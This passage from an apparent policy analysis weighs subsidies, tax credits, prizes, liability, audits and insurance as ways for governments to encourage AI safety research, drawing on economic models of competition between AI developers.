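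Honest safety work can also speed up the race. In Gan's model, companies develop faster when safety research becomes more productive, which offsets 26% to 34% of the gain. Risk still falls, so a subsidy is worth less but still has value.

Subsidising the wrong companies could do harm. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidising the more cautious developers does not reliably promote safety. If safety measures greatly reduce performance, a subsidy that brings rivals closer together can lead all of them to cut corners. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model, however, extra resources can allow both speed and safety when there are few companies, though each new competitor makes the race riskier. UChicago News summarises the model in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A subsidy tied to safety work is less dangerous than general support such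 as free computing, but these models undermine Arbel's claim that positive incentives have little downside.

#### Spending without results

A company can spend heavily on safety and learn nothing useful. An antibiotic developer can also spend heavily and learn nothing useful, but the public can eventually count the approved drugs. Americans for Responsible Innovation's publication requirement would provide some evidence of what the money bought and let rivals use the research. But papers are easier to produce than safer models, and the credit would pay as much for a weak paper as for a strong one.

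A government could pay part of the subsidy up front and the rest only if an independent laboratory reproduced the findings or another developer adopted the method. This would combine a subsidy with a prize, like the staged payments in ERG's study of antibiotics. Both conditions are easier to verify than safety.

#### Rules instead of payments

Liability and regulation may cost taxpayers less than a subsidy. In Tsoy's model, fines for accidents and compulsory audits raise safety investment without public money. They also cut profits, which might slow the adoption of AI or drive a developer out of the market. Tsoy assumes regulators enforce the rules perfectly, which they could not do today without an agreed test of safety.

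Arbel replies that mandates have little political support in the United States, while a tax credit would not require any company to slow down, and that research funded now would help regulators write better rules later. His political argument has weakened since he wrote it in April 2026, because six companies have accepted audits under the White House Accord, though the accord does not limit how fast they develop AI.

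Liability makes a company pay for its own accidents but does not reward it for discoveries that prevent a rival's. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore regards public grants as essential, and suggests that compulsory insurance might also help. An insurer that covers several developers would save money whenever research made any of them safer.

The case for subsidies is weakest when they pay companies to delay, because a company that waits alone would need a large sum that no one could verify, and companies that wait together may not need any. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists advance commitments, tax credits and public purchasing alongside liability and insurance as ways to encourage protection against AI's harms, and governments can combine subsidies with liability and insurance. They would get more for their money by funding research that every developer can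 use and relying on common rules to slow all developers down.
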